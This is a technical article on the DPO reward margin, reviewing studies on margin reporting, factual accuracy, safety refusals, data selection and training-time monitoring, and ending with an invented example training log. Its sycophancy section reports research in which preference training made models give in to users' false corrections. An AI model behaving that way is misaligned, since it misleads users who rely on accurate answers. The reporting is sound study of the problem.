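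The reported margin appears to include β, because doubling β from 0.0005 to 0.001 roughly doubled the margin, from 1.4 to 3.1. Pollanen trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradients, so two runs with such small values of β should change the model by similar amounts. If the margin includes β, they did, since dividing each margin by β gives shifts of 2,800 and 3,100. Xu and colleagues' growth formula implies that the shift is roughly proportional to 1/β late in training. The table shows five of Mistral's 13 settings.

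| β | Reported margin | Implied shift if the margin contains β | Logic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 | −0.40 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 3,100 | −0.65 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | 913 | +0.16 |
| 0.02 | 5.0 | 250 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 83 | −0.38 |

Dividing all 13 margins by β changes their correlation with Mistral's logic score from about +0.26 to −0.61. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on a detail that the paper leaves out.

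If the margins contain β, the interpretation could also reverse. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger preference pressure, but in that case training with the largest β separated the chosen and rejected responses least. The paper does not list LLaMA's margins, so readers cannot repeat the calculation for the −0.91. If those margins also rose with β, the lower logic scores may belong to the models that training changed least.

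### Does the path matter?

Pollanen also tested whether a period of training at a higher β does lasting damage. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01. Each group had five seeds.

| Test | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
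| Formatting | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The second group did worse on all three tests, which Pollanen attributes to the earlier exposure to a higher β. But that group also trained for twice as long, and longer preference training can itself damage a model. Without a comparison group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, the experiment can't separate the effect of the order of the settings from the effect of the amount of training.

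### Large margins with little visible damage

In other experiments, models with very different margins performed similarly. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a version of SimPO that assumes a small share of the labels are wrong, which keeps the margin from growing without limit. As they raised that share from 1% to 20%, the final margin fell from 1,605 to 341, but downstream accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

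They also tested three models on IFEval, the benchmark of explicit instructions, after training on UltraFeedback:

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1% | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| IPO | 64.2% | 59.7% | 70.3% |
| DPO | 65.1% | 60.6% | 71.9% |

In the same paper's other experiments, DPO's log-probability margins reached the hundreds while IPO's stayed near 5. If the margins differed as much here, the larger ones did not visibly harm instruction-following. DPO and IPO differ by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, so this is not strong evidence that larger margins help either.

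Xu and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam. Accuracy there was only about 12%, so a decline would be hard to detect.

### Factual accuracy

*The Alignment Paradox* tracks factual accuracy during a training run. The experiment trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the preference data and tested the model on 22,267 factual questions. A second run capped the reward margin in the loss at 3.8, or lower where the reference model was uncertain. In the table, a confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%.

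| Pass | DPO accuracy | DPO confident errors | Capped accuracy | Capped confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

This comparison comes closer to an experiment on the margin than a correlation does, because the two runs differ in whether the margin can keep growing. But a pair stops contributing to training once it reaches the cap, so the capped run also trained less in its later passes. Stopping ordinary DPO after one pass gave the same accuracy. The result therefore supports limiting prolonged preference training, either with a cap or by stopping early.

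The margin that *The Alignment Paradox* reports is the gap between the two highest logits when the model picks a token, not the reward margin. Under ordinary DPO, this gap grew from 3.61 to 4.51. A larger gap makes the model more certain of its choice, whether or not the choice is right. With Qwen3-8B, the gap did not grow uncontrollably and the cap made almost no difference, so the damage does not occur in every model.

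Shorter training can also reduce factual accuracy if the labels reward something else. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that standard DPO raised Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8% and Gemma-2-2B's from 9.8% to 14.2%. It attributes the increases to standard preference training rewarding fluent, confident answers whether or not they are correct. A version with a margin term based on factuality lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, with a small loss of helpfulness. Requiring a larger margin can therefore improve factual accuracy when the chosen and rejected responses differ in factuality.

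*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports the most favourable figures. Its preference pairs tested whether legal answers stuck to their sources and whether the model declined to answer when it should. After training on these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model ranked 91.7% of 156 test pairs correctly with DPO, compared with 58.3% with SFT. But the test used the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, which is also what DPO trains. The result shows that the model learned to rank such pairs, and the test did not measure whether it writes better-grounded answers.

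### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, can grow without any preference pair rewarding it directly. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 factual questions that models answered correctly, challenged the answers with objections such as "Are you sure?", and measured how often the models switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

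Only 11 of roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them rewarded giving in to a false correction. Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect on sycophancy to two Qwen models that wrote many of the responses. The one that wrote the chosen responses was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the one that wrote the rejected responses. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

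Both runs trained the model to widen the gap between the same responses, but the responses chosen in one run were rejected in the other. So even a very large margin would not show whether sycophancy had risen or fallen, which depends on what else separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

As Blank and colleagues increased the number of training pairs, sycophancy rose along much the same curve as ranking accuracy. This didn't happen with every dataset. The official Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters became slightly less sycophantic after DPO, but when the researchers retrained it on responses from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

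A low loss does not have to come with sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) repeated the Olmo 3 training at lower learning rates, which reduced sycophancy only by leaving the final DPO loss higher. Penalizing the model for relying on an internal feature linked to sycophancy avoided most of this trade-off.

DPO can also reduce sycophancy when the pairs target it. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), training on 1,000 such pairs lowered the sycophancy rate from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The pairs included opinions on both sides so that the models couldn't succeed by always disagreeing.

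### Refusing harmful requests

The safety results are equally mixed. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) found that DPO raised the refusal rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28% to 99%. It also found that DPO taught a 0.5-billion-parameter model to refuse without making the model's recognition of danger any more accessible in its internal representations, which refusal rates alone would not have shown.

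By contrast, the model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* still complied with harmful requests after DPO. The chosen reward was +0.85, so at β = 0.1 the preferred refusals had become about 4,900 times more likely. Likelihood displacement was therefore not the cause, unlike in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

The developers tried DPO again on the next version of the model, using about 28,400 pairs from an outside dataset, but again it did not make the model safe. Supervised training on refusals mixed with ordinary helpful answers worked. The resulting model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests outside its training data and 9.2% of 184 requests that it should have answered.

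## Choosing training pairs by their margin

Developers also use margins to decide which preference pairs to train on or how much weight to give each one. Before training, the model's own reward margin can't help with selection because it is zero for every pair. Developers instead use the implicit-reward gap of another model that has already gone through DPO, the gap between a separate reward model's scores, or the difference between the grades annotators gave the two responses.

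*Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit-reward gaps and reward-model gaps. For some pairs with large positive implicit gaps, the reward model scored the rejected response well above the chosen one. Pairs with a large gap under one reward model could also be near-ties under another of similar accuracy. Implicit gaps from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed much more closely with each other.

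### Keeping pairs with small gaps

One rule keeps the pairs with the smallest margins, as scored by a DPO model other than the one being trained. DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, so a model should learn little from a pair that is easy to separate. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin scored four datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then trained a different model, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

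The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which are statistically adjusted to reduce the advantage of longer answers. The last column shows results for a rival method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. Qi, Xu and Jin say this method favours large margins.

| Dataset | Pairs | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | Large margins, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
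| SHP | 385,000 | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

The selected tenth matched or beat the full dataset every time. The random tenth is the fairer baseline, because it also beat the full dataset on Skywork. Choosing pairs with small gaps added a modest but consistent 0.9 to 1.3 points over random selection.

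The explanation is less well supported than the result. Every pair starts with the same weight in the new model, however easy it was for the outside model, so the explanation holds only if pairs that are hard for one model are also hard for another. Selecting pairs with Gemma 2 or Tülu 3 models worked almost as well, which gives this assumption some support.

The rule also uses signed gaps, so "smallest" means most negative, not closest to zero. If the outside model's ranking contradicts the label on more than a tenth of the pairs, the rule selects only from those pairs. This is likely, since the implicit rewards that Razin and colleagues tested misranked about 35% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Some of the selected pairs must be hard and others mislabelled, and the gap doesn't show which are which.

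### Keeping pairs with large gaps

The opposite rule is meant to select pairs with reliable labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the worse response 45% of the time when the true rewards differ by only 0.2, so a dataset with one vote per pair will contain many wrong labels among its small-gap pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also warns that these pairs are more likely to be mislabelled, but argues that they can still help if developers train on them differently.

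*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested the effect of gap size by spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order. This makes the smallest gap between any two responses as large as possible. Models trained on the evenly spaced scores ordered responses more accurately, especially the closest pairs. The advantage shrank with more data, so large gaps should help most when pairs are scarce.

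The best results for large gaps come from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They scored responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model and built six datasets for training Tülu 3 8B. Before DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

| Dataset | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
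| A with better rejected responses | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| B | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| B with worse rejected responses | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| C | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| D | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Dataset A beat B by 4.6 points and C beat D by 3.0. A and C had larger gaps but also better chosen responses, even though Pan and colleagues describe chosen quality as constant in these comparisons. When the researchers changed only the rejected responses, a larger gap added just 1.4 points for A and 0.8 for B.

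### The quality of the chosen response

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst. When the best response was always the chosen one, using the worst instead of the second-best as the rejected one raised the win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. The win rate rose more, from 25.8% to 36.5%, when the worst response was always rejected and the chosen one improved from fourth-best to best. Both changes widened the gap, but the small gain from the first suggests that a wider gap contributes little by itself. SFT on the best responses alone reached 35.8%.

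Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen responses come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones independently from another, $\pi_l$. Response $a$ then beats response $b$ in the data at a rate of $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ and loses at a rate of $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The ideal margin is the logarithm of the ratio of these rates, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

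Suppose a prompt has a good, a mediocre and a bad response, all equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta = 1$. The chosen responses are 90% good, 5% mediocre and 5% bad, and the rejected ones are 10% good, 60% mediocre and 30% bad. The optimal policy then gives the good response 97% of the time. That figure is still 97% if the rejected responses are 10% good, 30% mediocre and 60% bad.

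This example shows that the quality of rejected responses can be unimportant, but it may matter in other cases. In the formula, doubling a response's share of the rejected distribution has the same effect as halving its share of the chosen distribution.

### Requiring a larger rating gap

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested choosing pairs by the gap in annotators' grades. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote several answers per prompt. GPT-4o graded these answers and one of its own from 0 to 6, and the researchers ran DPO on pairs whose grades differed by at least a set amount.

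| Required gap | Selected pairs | Average grade of rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The starting model scored 31.7%, so even the smallest set produced a clear gain. At 32 pairs per update, training on that set took fewer than 100 updates over the three rounds, compared with thousands for the largest set. The chosen answers averaged between 5.8 and 6.0 throughout, so the flat win rates fit Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answers matters most.

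But the settings with larger gaps also had fewer pairs. Each large-gap pair may have improved the model much more, but having fewer of them may have cancelled the benefit. Tsai and colleagues also ran each setting only once and used GPT-4o as both the grader and the judge. The differences between settings are too small to show that a gap of 3 is best.

### Desired and incidental differences

Two responses can differ in quality, but also in length, style and wording. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure called the distance-calibrated reward margin, which divides the desired difference by the total difference:

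$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward-model gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs have the same reward gap. If one has 100 edits and a log-probability difference of 20, and the other has 500 and 200, the first pair's DCRM is almost six times as high.

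Huang and Goyal trained small Llama and Gemma models on datasets built from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in AlpacaEval win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Edit distance and log-probability difference correlated at −0.51 and −0.55, so these measures of incidental differences predicted the improvement at least as well as the reward gap did.

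They also used DCRM to select pairs from a fixed pool of responses. For responses written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this selection lowered the average reward gap by about 15% and still improved the trained model. But pairs can be too similar. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the pairs with the most similar hidden representations contributed most to likelihood displacement.

### Where the rejected responses come from

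*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the source of the rejected ones. Qwen2.5 models first learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to coding problems, then trained with DPO on 24,248 pairs. Every rejected response was a solution that failed at least one test, except in a control that used gibberish. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 5,000 new problems.

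| Source of rejected responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (more SFT on the chosen responses) | 60.9% |
| Gibberish of the same length | 60.9% |
| 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | 62.5% |
| 3-billion-parameter Qwen model | 62.6% |
| The 14-billion-parameter model before any of this training | 59.6% |
| The 14-billion-parameter model after SFT | 58.2% |

When the chosen responses were identical, changing the rejected ones moved accuracy by more than 4 points, so rejected responses can matter a good deal. This limits how far Pan and colleagues' conclusion applies, although they varied the quality of rejected responses rather than their source, and none of their five benchmarks tested coding.

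The researchers then checked whether the reward margin, likelihood changes or gradient measurements would have identified the better sources. None did so consistently. The margin did rank three sources in the same order as their accuracies. On 512 fixed pairs per source, the log-probability changes imply margins of about 5.3 for the 3-billion-parameter source, 3.6 for the original model and 1.0 for the model after SFT. But training suppressed gibberish more strongly than the smaller models' failed solutions, and suppressing gibberish brought no gain over SFT.

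The likelihood of the rejected responses under the reference model was a better guide. Sources with less likely responses gave higher accuracy at every model size, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Choosing less likely responses from the same source also helped. In the clearest case, doing so reached 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for choosing more likely ones.

This may not conflict with the squeezing effect, which is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable, because the rejected responses here were still fairly likely. Even those from the smallest model had a geometric mean token probability of about 68%, compared with 92% for the student's own responses.

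### Setting a different margin for each pair

Developers can require a larger margin for stronger preferences instead of discarding pairs. Chittepu and colleagues did this by asking which of two preference pairs showed the stronger preference. They then used the weaker pair's current margin, kept within fixed limits, as the target for the stronger pair, so the method needed no numerical grades during training.

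One version compared pairs at random, so stronger preferences received more training. With this version, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.2%, compared with 11.7% for plain DPO and 12.4% when the target came from annotators' grades. A second version, which represented every pair equally, ranked more test pairs correctly than the other methods, but its win rate was 12.3%.

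Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the second version overfitted weak, noisy preferences. When they replaced its strength labels with uninformative ones, its accuracy on test pairs rose slightly. The extra accuracy therefore probably came from training on weak pairs rather than from the strength labels.

### Can the two rules be reconciled?

The two rules usually measure different gaps, so they conflict less than they seem to. A small implicit gap suggests that the model has not learned the preference, and a large reward-model gap suggests that the label is right. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the rules by measuring how far the model's current implicit gap falls short of the reward-model gap.

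Suppose both gaps are on the same scale. A pair with a reward-model gap of 3 and an implicit margin of 0.5 has a shortfall of 2.5, so it is worth training on. If the implicit margin is 2.8, the shortfall is only 0.2 and little remains to learn. A pair with a reward-model gap of 0.2 and an implicit margin of 0.1 also has a small shortfall, 0.1, though the small-gap rule would favour it. Huang and colleagues report that selecting pairs by shortfall gave better training data than using either gap alone, across several base models and training losses.

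The accuracy of the reward model limits how well the combination works. Individual near-ties are especially hard to identify. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the chance that a pair is really a tie and reduces the pair's influence accordingly. On a dataset with several raters per pair, the average estimate was only slightly higher when most raters called the pair a tie (10.0%) than when the raters agreed (8.1%).

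A single pair's margin is weak evidence of how useful the pair is for training. A small or negative margin can come from a useful hard case, a tie or a wrong label, and a large one can come from a difference in style. The margin doesn't measure how good the chosen response is in absolute terms, so developers who already have a reward model should also check that response's own score.

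## What to measure alongside the margin

The easiest check on a rising margin is to plot the chosen and rejected rewards as separate curves, which training software already logs. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the margin typically grows because rejected responses become less likely, not because chosen ones become more likely.

Separate curves for the chosen and rejected rewards can also expose errors in the margin. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* shows sample output with a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The two rewards differ by about 0.021, ten times the printed margin. The larger figure is probably right, because the printed loss of 0.684 is possible only if the average margin is at least 0.0187. The guide's example uses $\beta = 0.1$, so the software may have multiplied by $\beta$ twice.

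### Is a positive chosen reward a good sign?

The best-known evidence for watching the chosen reward comes from *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (June 2026). Jiaqiang Tang tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as a customer-service agent on tau2-bench, a set of 375 simulated airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks. Tang first added ToolGraph, a system that guides the agent's choice of tools, and then built 161 preference pairs from points where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions. The successful attempt's action became the chosen response.

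ToolGraph raised the average score from 0.304 to 0.338, and the best DPO model reached 0.355. Tang compared 16 DPO configurations with different values of $\beta$, learning rates and numbers of steps, and concluded that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to the right checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy. The paper gives figures for three of them:

| Configuration | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy | Result |
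|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.20$, 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| $\beta = 0.20$, 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| $\beta = 0.15$, 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses in airline and retail |

The worst model has both the largest margin and the highest accuracy. But these rows can't show that the chosen reward is more informative than the margin, because picking the smallest margin would have selected the same model. We would need figures for the other 13 configurations to tell the two selection rules apart.

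The scores are also limited evidence. The banking score fell from 0.058 before DPO to 0.01, or from about six solved tasks in 97 to about one. The DPO gain of 0.017 comes from three rounds of testing and could be due to chance. Tang built the pairs from attempts at the same 375 tasks used for testing, and tested only one model.

A negative chosen reward is not always a bad sign. In the summarisation runs of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, win rates at first improved as the chosen reward fell, which is consistent with the fall reflecting movement away from the reference model. Shi and colleagues found the best answers at intermediate chosen likelihoods. A quadratic fit between likelihood and win probability had about 25% less error than a straight line.

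The two sets of results may differ because their chosen responses were selected differently. In the earlier example, DPO raised the probability of a good answer from 50% to 80%, but the average chosen log-probability fell by 0.22 because half the chosen responses were a mediocre answer. If they had all been the good answer, the average would have risen by 0.47. Tang's chosen actions came from successful attempts, and a filter removed many pairs that contradicted the benchmark's annotations, so a fall in their probability is more worrying than a fall for chosen responses of mixed quality.

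A model can also get worse at a task while its chosen reward is positive. In Yuan's runs on company filings, the chosen responses ended slightly more likely than under the reference model (by 0.052 nats per token), yet routing accuracy fell by 30 points. When Yuan measured the same adapters on the 16-bit model, the change was −0.028, so a check of the sign alone would have passed the model in one precision and failed it in the other.

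### Entropy and probability mass

Shi and colleagues propose two other warning signs, both based on the ten tokens that the model considers most likely at each step. If their probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$, then the *top-ten mass* is their sum, $M$, and the *top-ten entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads that mass:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i, \qquad H_{10} = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{p_i}{M} \log_2 \frac{p_i}{M}.$$

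The entropy is zero when one token has all the mass and about 3.3 bits when all ten are equally likely. (The paper gives the maximum as 1, so it may have rescaled the values, which would not affect the trend.)

Entropy often rises early in DPO training. The chosen response's tokens start out likely, and as they lose probability, other reasonable tokens gain it. Shi and colleagues link this stage to more varied and better answers. If entropy then starts falling while the chosen response is still becoming less likely, the model is concentrating its probability on tokens other than the chosen ones. An invented example with ten possible tokens shows the sequence:

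| Stage | Chosen token | One rival token | Each of eight others | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 91% | 1% | 1% | 0.72 bits |
| Middle | 55% | 5% | 5% | 2.42 bits |
| Late | 1% | 91% | 1% | 0.72 bits |

The entropy is the same at the start and at the end, although the model now prefers a different token. The warning sign is therefore the change in the entropy's direction, read together with the chosen likelihood, rather than any particular entropy level. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the squeezing effect grows stronger late in DPO training, which makes it a plausible cause of this change.

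When the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens falls, the model is giving more probability to the thousands of less likely ones, so sampling picks an odd token more often. Shi and colleagues mention unwanted switches between languages as one possible result.

Entropy has been the more reliable of the two signals. In the DPO and IPO runs, its turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. In the 35-billion-parameter runs, the settings with the clearest drop in entropy after 500 steps also lost win probability. With the hinge loss, answers got worse even though entropy kept rising, and the mass signal did appear. It did not appear in the paper's additional experiments.

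Shi and colleagues call both signs strong predictors, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. They don't report how often either sign gave a false alarm or missed a decline. They also suggest stopping once entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't give a value for it. A sensible value would depend on the task, since a request for a random number, for instance, should produce high entropy.

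Both measures take little extra compute because the model already computes the probabilities, but developers usually have to add them to the log. TRL instead logs the entropy of the whole distribution, which can rise because tokens outside the top ten gain probability, even while the top-ten entropy falls.

### KL divergence from the reference model

Measuring KL divergence requires generating answers at each checkpoint and scoring them with both models. The simplest estimate averages the difference in log-probability over the sampled answers, but it can vary a lot between samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces this variation by using every possible next token at each step, not just the sampled one:

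$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\, \log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right].$$

Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to token $v$ at step $t$, given the answer so far. This takes little extra computation, because both models already compute these probabilities.

KL divergence may help predict how much ability a model loses, but the evidence comes mainly from reinforcement learning and SFT rather than DPO. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL measured on the new task reliably predicted how much a model forgot. In one experiment with a small image classifier, the relationship between KL and forgetting followed the same curve under both training methods. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship in language models. KL had a correlation of 0.52 with losses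 on other tasks, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting.

The choice of prompts is one possible reason. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting KL on the current task prevents forgetting only if the old and new tasks have similar data. Yuan measured KL on extraction, where it reached just 0.082 nats per token and accuracy held up. That figure does not measure drift on routing, where most of the damage occurred. KL should therefore be measured on prompts from each ability that matters.

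Even then, it measures only the amount of change, so no single value of KL marks the best checkpoint.

### Response length

Once the model has generated answers, counting their tokens takes almost no extra work. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026), a DPO model's answers were 3.7 times as long as the starting model's on IFBench, an instruction-following test, and 24% longer on ToolBench. The DPO model also scored lower on several measures. The extra length may not have caused the lower scores, but such a large increase is a good reason to read the answers.

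Response length should be measured separately because the chosen reward is not a reliable proxy for it. Shi and colleagues found no clear correlation between the likelihood of chosen responses and the length of the model's answers, with coefficients of −0.11 and +0.20 for their two model sizes.

Length is also an incomplete measure, because some tasks need longer answers and a model can become less accurate while its answers stay the same length. An average can hide a few answers that repeat themselves until they reach the token limit, so it helps to track the share of such answers.

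### Sampled answers at several checkpoints

The most direct measure is the quality of the model's answers. Kathi, a Hugging Face forum user, reported in *DPOConfig* that the chosen reward improved under a DPO variant, but the model's outputs were repetitive and random. A few dozen sampled answers are enough to reveal such a failure.

Detecting smaller changes in win rate requires sampling more answers. Sampling 500 answers of 300 tokens at each of four checkpoints takes 600,000 generated tokens and 2,000 judgments, and each win rate still has a standard error of about 2 points. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes the comparisons more precise.

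Developers can save checkpoints during training and measure their win rates afterwards, so *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) goes too far in arguing that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor win rate during training. But the paper shows why held-out loss is a risky substitute for win rate. In its DPO runs, higher held-out loss went with better win rates, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss meant choosing a worse model.

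Tests of sampled answers can miss problems in situations they don't cover. The DPO model in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* beat its starting model on the first turn of a conversation in all eight languages tested, but was worse in all eight by the third turn. Tang found that an early DPO model, trained without ToolGraph's planning prompt but used with it, lowered the agent's score from 0.349 to 0.296. Test conversations should therefore match real use in length and system prompt.

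### A worked training log

In the following invented log, a developer trains a chat model with $\beta = 0.1$ and saves four checkpoints. The rewards and accuracy come from held-out pairs. The win rate compares each checkpoint with the starting model on 500 prompts, and the mathematics test has 1,000 questions unrelated to the preference pairs.

| Measure | Start | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
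|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Chosen reward | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Rejected reward | 0 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −3.6 | −5.9 |
| Reward accuracy | – | 64% | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| Top-ten entropy (bits) | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Top-ten mass | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| KL per answer (nats) | 0 | 4 | 9 | 24 | 47 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 210 | 225 | 240 | 330 | 460 |
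| Win rate | 50% | 56% | 61% | 57% | 49% |
| Mathematics score | 72% | 72% | 71% | 66% | 60% |

Checkpoint 4 has the largest margin. But accuracy barely changes after checkpoint 2, so most of the margin's later growth comes from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The next step is to split the margin into its chosen and rejected parts. Up to checkpoint 2, the chosen responses lose 3 nats and the rejected ones lose 17. From checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 4, the chosen responses lose another 21 and the rejected ones another 42. The chosen responses therefore go from falling less than a fifth as fast as the rejected ones to falling half as fast. This change is a reason to investigate the run further, but not to discard it. A rule that required a positive chosen reward would exclude all four checkpoints, including the best one.

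Measuring entropy can help show where the lost probability is going. Entropy peaks at checkpoint 2, then falls while the chosen responses continue to become less likely. The top-ten mass hardly changes, so the probability is probably shifting to a few competing tokens rather than to thousands of unlikely ones.

KL rises at every checkpoint, so it can't identify the best one by itself. It is more useful alongside the win rate, which rises 11 points over the first 9 nats and falls 4 points over the next 15. Answers are also 38% longer at checkpoint 3 than at checkpoint 2.

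The difference in win rate between checkpoints 2 and 3 could be chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Many judges also favour long answers, so the win rate may overstate the quality of checkpoint 3. Checkpoint 2 is the better choice because its mathematics score is almost unchanged, while checkpoint 3's is 5 points lower.

The developer should keep checkpoint 2 and test it again on new prompts, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The falling chosen reward and growing KL would not have been good reasons to stop if the mathematics score and answer length had stayed steady at checkpoint 3 and the win rate had kept rising.

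### Testing whether the margin predicts quality

A developer who often trains similar models can test whether the margin is worth relying on in that setting by comparing runs that differ only in random seed. The data, $\beta$, loss type, reference model and numerical precision should stay the same. Kathi's experience shows why $\beta$ must be fixed. With TRL's SFT loss, which doesn't depend on $\beta$, a higher $\beta$ raised the chosen rewards in the plots because the software multiplied similar log-probability changes by a larger number, but the outputs didn't change significantly.

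The number of seeds needed depends on the model. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, the score for resisting false claims had a standard deviation of about 0.88 across five Mistral runs and 0.02 across five LLaMA runs with the same settings. Five seeds might be enough for LLaMA but too few for Mistral.

Before training, the developer should set aside held-out pairs and write down the checkpoint steps, the task scores and the result that would count as success. Yuan did much of this before running six of eight seeds, and one written prediction was wrong. Yuan had expected held-out margins to be larger for long answers than for tool commands at every checkpoint, but they were larger at only two of four checkpoints in 4-bit and none in 16-bit. Without a written prediction, it would have been easy to report only the checkpoints that matched the expectation.

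The analysis also has to separate the margin from training time, since both increase during a run. One solution is to remove each run's average and each checkpoint's average:

$$\tilde m_{st} = m_{st} - \bar m_s - \bar m_t + \bar m.$$

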